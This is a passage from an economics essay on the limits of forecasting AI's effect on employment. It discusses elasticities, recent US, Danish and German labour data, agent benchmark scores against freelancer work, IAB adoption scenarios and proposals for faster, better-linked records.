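An elasticity is most reliable for changes like those in the data it came from. Bossler and Popp's data cover 2012 to 2019, when German tightness only rose. Employers who raise pay when they are short of staff seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so if tightness fell, wages could well fall less than the estimates imply and employment could fall more. The elasticity may also depend on how tight the market is to begin with. In Brunner and Vogtenhuber's Austrian estimates, halving tightness lowers starting pay by 1 per cent on average but by 5 per cent in the occupations where workers are scarcest.

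Predictions about AI have to extrapolate even further beyond the data. Meng and Chen report that employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. In one of their comparisons, the data are compatible with any employment loss from zero to 0.39 per cent for each 1 per cent of working time done with AI. At 6.3 per cent of hours, the loss would be between zero and about 2.5 per cent. If the share of hours rose to a quarter, the range would be zero to almost 10 per cent. This assumes that each hour of AI use has the same effect on employment as use grows, which is doubtful. An assistant that helps with one clerical task in twenty probably makes a clerk more useful, but one that handles nineteen of the twenty may make the clerk unnecessary.

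### The technology has changed since the data ended

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish records end in December 2024. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) dates three stages of generative AI by when people began to use each widely at work. Chatbots reached that point in March 2023, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) in January 2025, and agents (which carry out longer tasks on a computer by themselves) in January 2026. By those dates, the Danish finding of no change in pay or hours covers only the first stage.

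The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much has changed. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. There are 240 projects, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. By November the best score was 41.3 per cent, from the model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes. The previous version had scored 17.9 per cent.

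Some of the gain by July came from a better setup around the model. A second agent checked each piece of work and sent it back for correction, and the best model could spend up to $150 on a project, while the others had $50. This hardly matters for a forecast, since employers can buy the same setup.

A forecast from earlier data could fail suddenly once automation becomes cheaper than human work. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000, or about $600 each. If an agent spends $150 on every attempt and succeeds in 16.1 per cent of cases, each accepted project costs about $930, more than the freelancer. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, it costs about $360. These figures are rough, because agents may spend less than their limit and somebody has to check the work. Firms have little reason to replace a person until the machine is cheaper, but then they may do it quickly. Even very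 good records from before that point would show almost no effect.

Progress on a benchmark does not translate into equal progress on ordinary jobs. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer with similar results still needs people for the work, though perhaps fewer than before.

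The labour-market estimates also seem to be changing. Dominski and colleagues asked three language models how much of each occupation's work AI could do at each stage, and compared the rise in this score with changes in employment in the American Current Population Survey. Occupations whose score rose more did not lose employment overall. But over three-year periods ending in 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation of the rise in the score, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for periods ending in 2025. A standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

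The economists do not claim that AI caused the fall, which came mostly from office and customer-service work, and particularly from young people without a degree. Adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduces the estimate by up to half. If AI was the cause, a forecast based on the 2025 estimate would have been too low by about half within a year. Brookings warns that even robust findings about current language models could soon become obsolete, and the 2025 estimate looks like an early example.

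### Scenarios: where the assumptions do the work

One way around these limits is to model what would happen if AI spread in a certain way, rather than extrapolate from past estimates. The IAB has done this for Germany. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025) compare a scenario with rapid AI adoption to a reference scenario over 15 years. With rapid adoption, about 800,000 jobs are lost and 800,000 gained by 2040, so total employment is roughly the same in both scenarios.

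The economists assume most of the inputs that decide the result:

- Germany has enough computing capacity in its data centres.
- Firms invest up front, and each industry takes up AI at its own pace.
- AI saves materials, raises productivity or opens new sales opportunities, to a degree that differs by industry.
- Other countries benefit about as much as Germany does, which also affects import prices.

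With these inputs, the economy grows 0.8 percentage points a year faster than in the reference scenario. Demand for labour first rises as firms build infrastructure and prepare data, dips slightly as work becomes more efficient, and recovers towards the end, mainly because of new business models. IT and information services end up with about 110,000 more workers than in the reference scenario, and business support services with about 120,000 fewer.

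The final balance depends heavily on the last step. Growth of 0.8 percentage points a year adds up to about 13 per cent more output after 15 years, produced by about the same number of people. If output per worker rose by that much but firms sold only half of the extra output, Germany would need nearly 6 per cent fewer workers. That is about 2.6 million of the 45 million jobs it had in 2019, more than three times the 800,000. Employment registers cannot provide a better estimate of the share sold, because they contain no data on future sales.

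About a third of staff leave German workplaces each year, which is some 12 million departures. The scenario's 800,000 lost jobs, spread over 15 years, come to about 53,000 a year, so employers could in principle make the whole reduction by not replacing some of the people who leave. German plants with robots adjusted in much this way, by hiring fewer young people. Even if total employment ends up unchanged, people starting out in business support could therefore face a decade of poor job prospects.

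Unlike an elasticity, a scenario has intermediate steps that can be checked as time passes. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, report that the share of German establishments using generative AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025. If uptake in an industry is much faster than Zika and colleagues assumed, the forecast for that industry will need revising long before 2040. This comparison will be rough, because most establishments using generative AI rely on free tools and only about half have spent money on the technology.

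### What quicker and better-linked records could improve

Timely evidence matters more for AI than it did for robots. The Danish study appeared in March 2026, 15 months after its data ended, and the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. Microdata from the American Current Population Survey come out within weeks, so Dominski and colleagues could include June 2026. But the survey is small and cannot follow people through a career or link them to their co-workers.

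Germany could publish early estimates from the IAB's six-month files, although these lack the notifications that employers file late. Researchers could estimate the usual size of the resulting error by comparing earlier six-month files with the complete ones, then report it as a margin of error with the early estimates.

Linking vacancies to hires would also help researchers tell a fall in demand from a shortage of workers. When an accounts clerk retires and no new clerk appears in the register, the firm may have stopped looking, or it may have advertised for months without finding anyone. The two cases call for opposite forecasts. Researchers can tell them apart in Austria's records for vacancies that employers register. German researchers would need the link between online advertisements and social security records that Janssen and colleagues are working on.

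The largest gap is probably in measures of AI use. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on actual use, so the choice of measure can change which workers count as affected. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tests this by running the same regression on the same people and changing only the exposure score. Meng and Chen ask for a more basic measure, the number of hours that people in each occupation spend using AI. Workers in two occupations with the same exposure score could use AI for 2 and 20 per cent of their time, and a forecast that treats the occupations alike will be wrong for at least one of them.

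The survey behind Friedrich and Kagerl's figures could supply part of this if researchers linked it to employment biographies every year, showing which workplaces began using AI and when. It would still miss the self-employed, whom the German registers leave out, and the Remote Labor Index tests the kind of work that freelancers sell. The best current source on them may be freelance platforms. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with the projects that clients post, and finds that demand for freelance work is shifting. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so independent researchers should have access to the same data.
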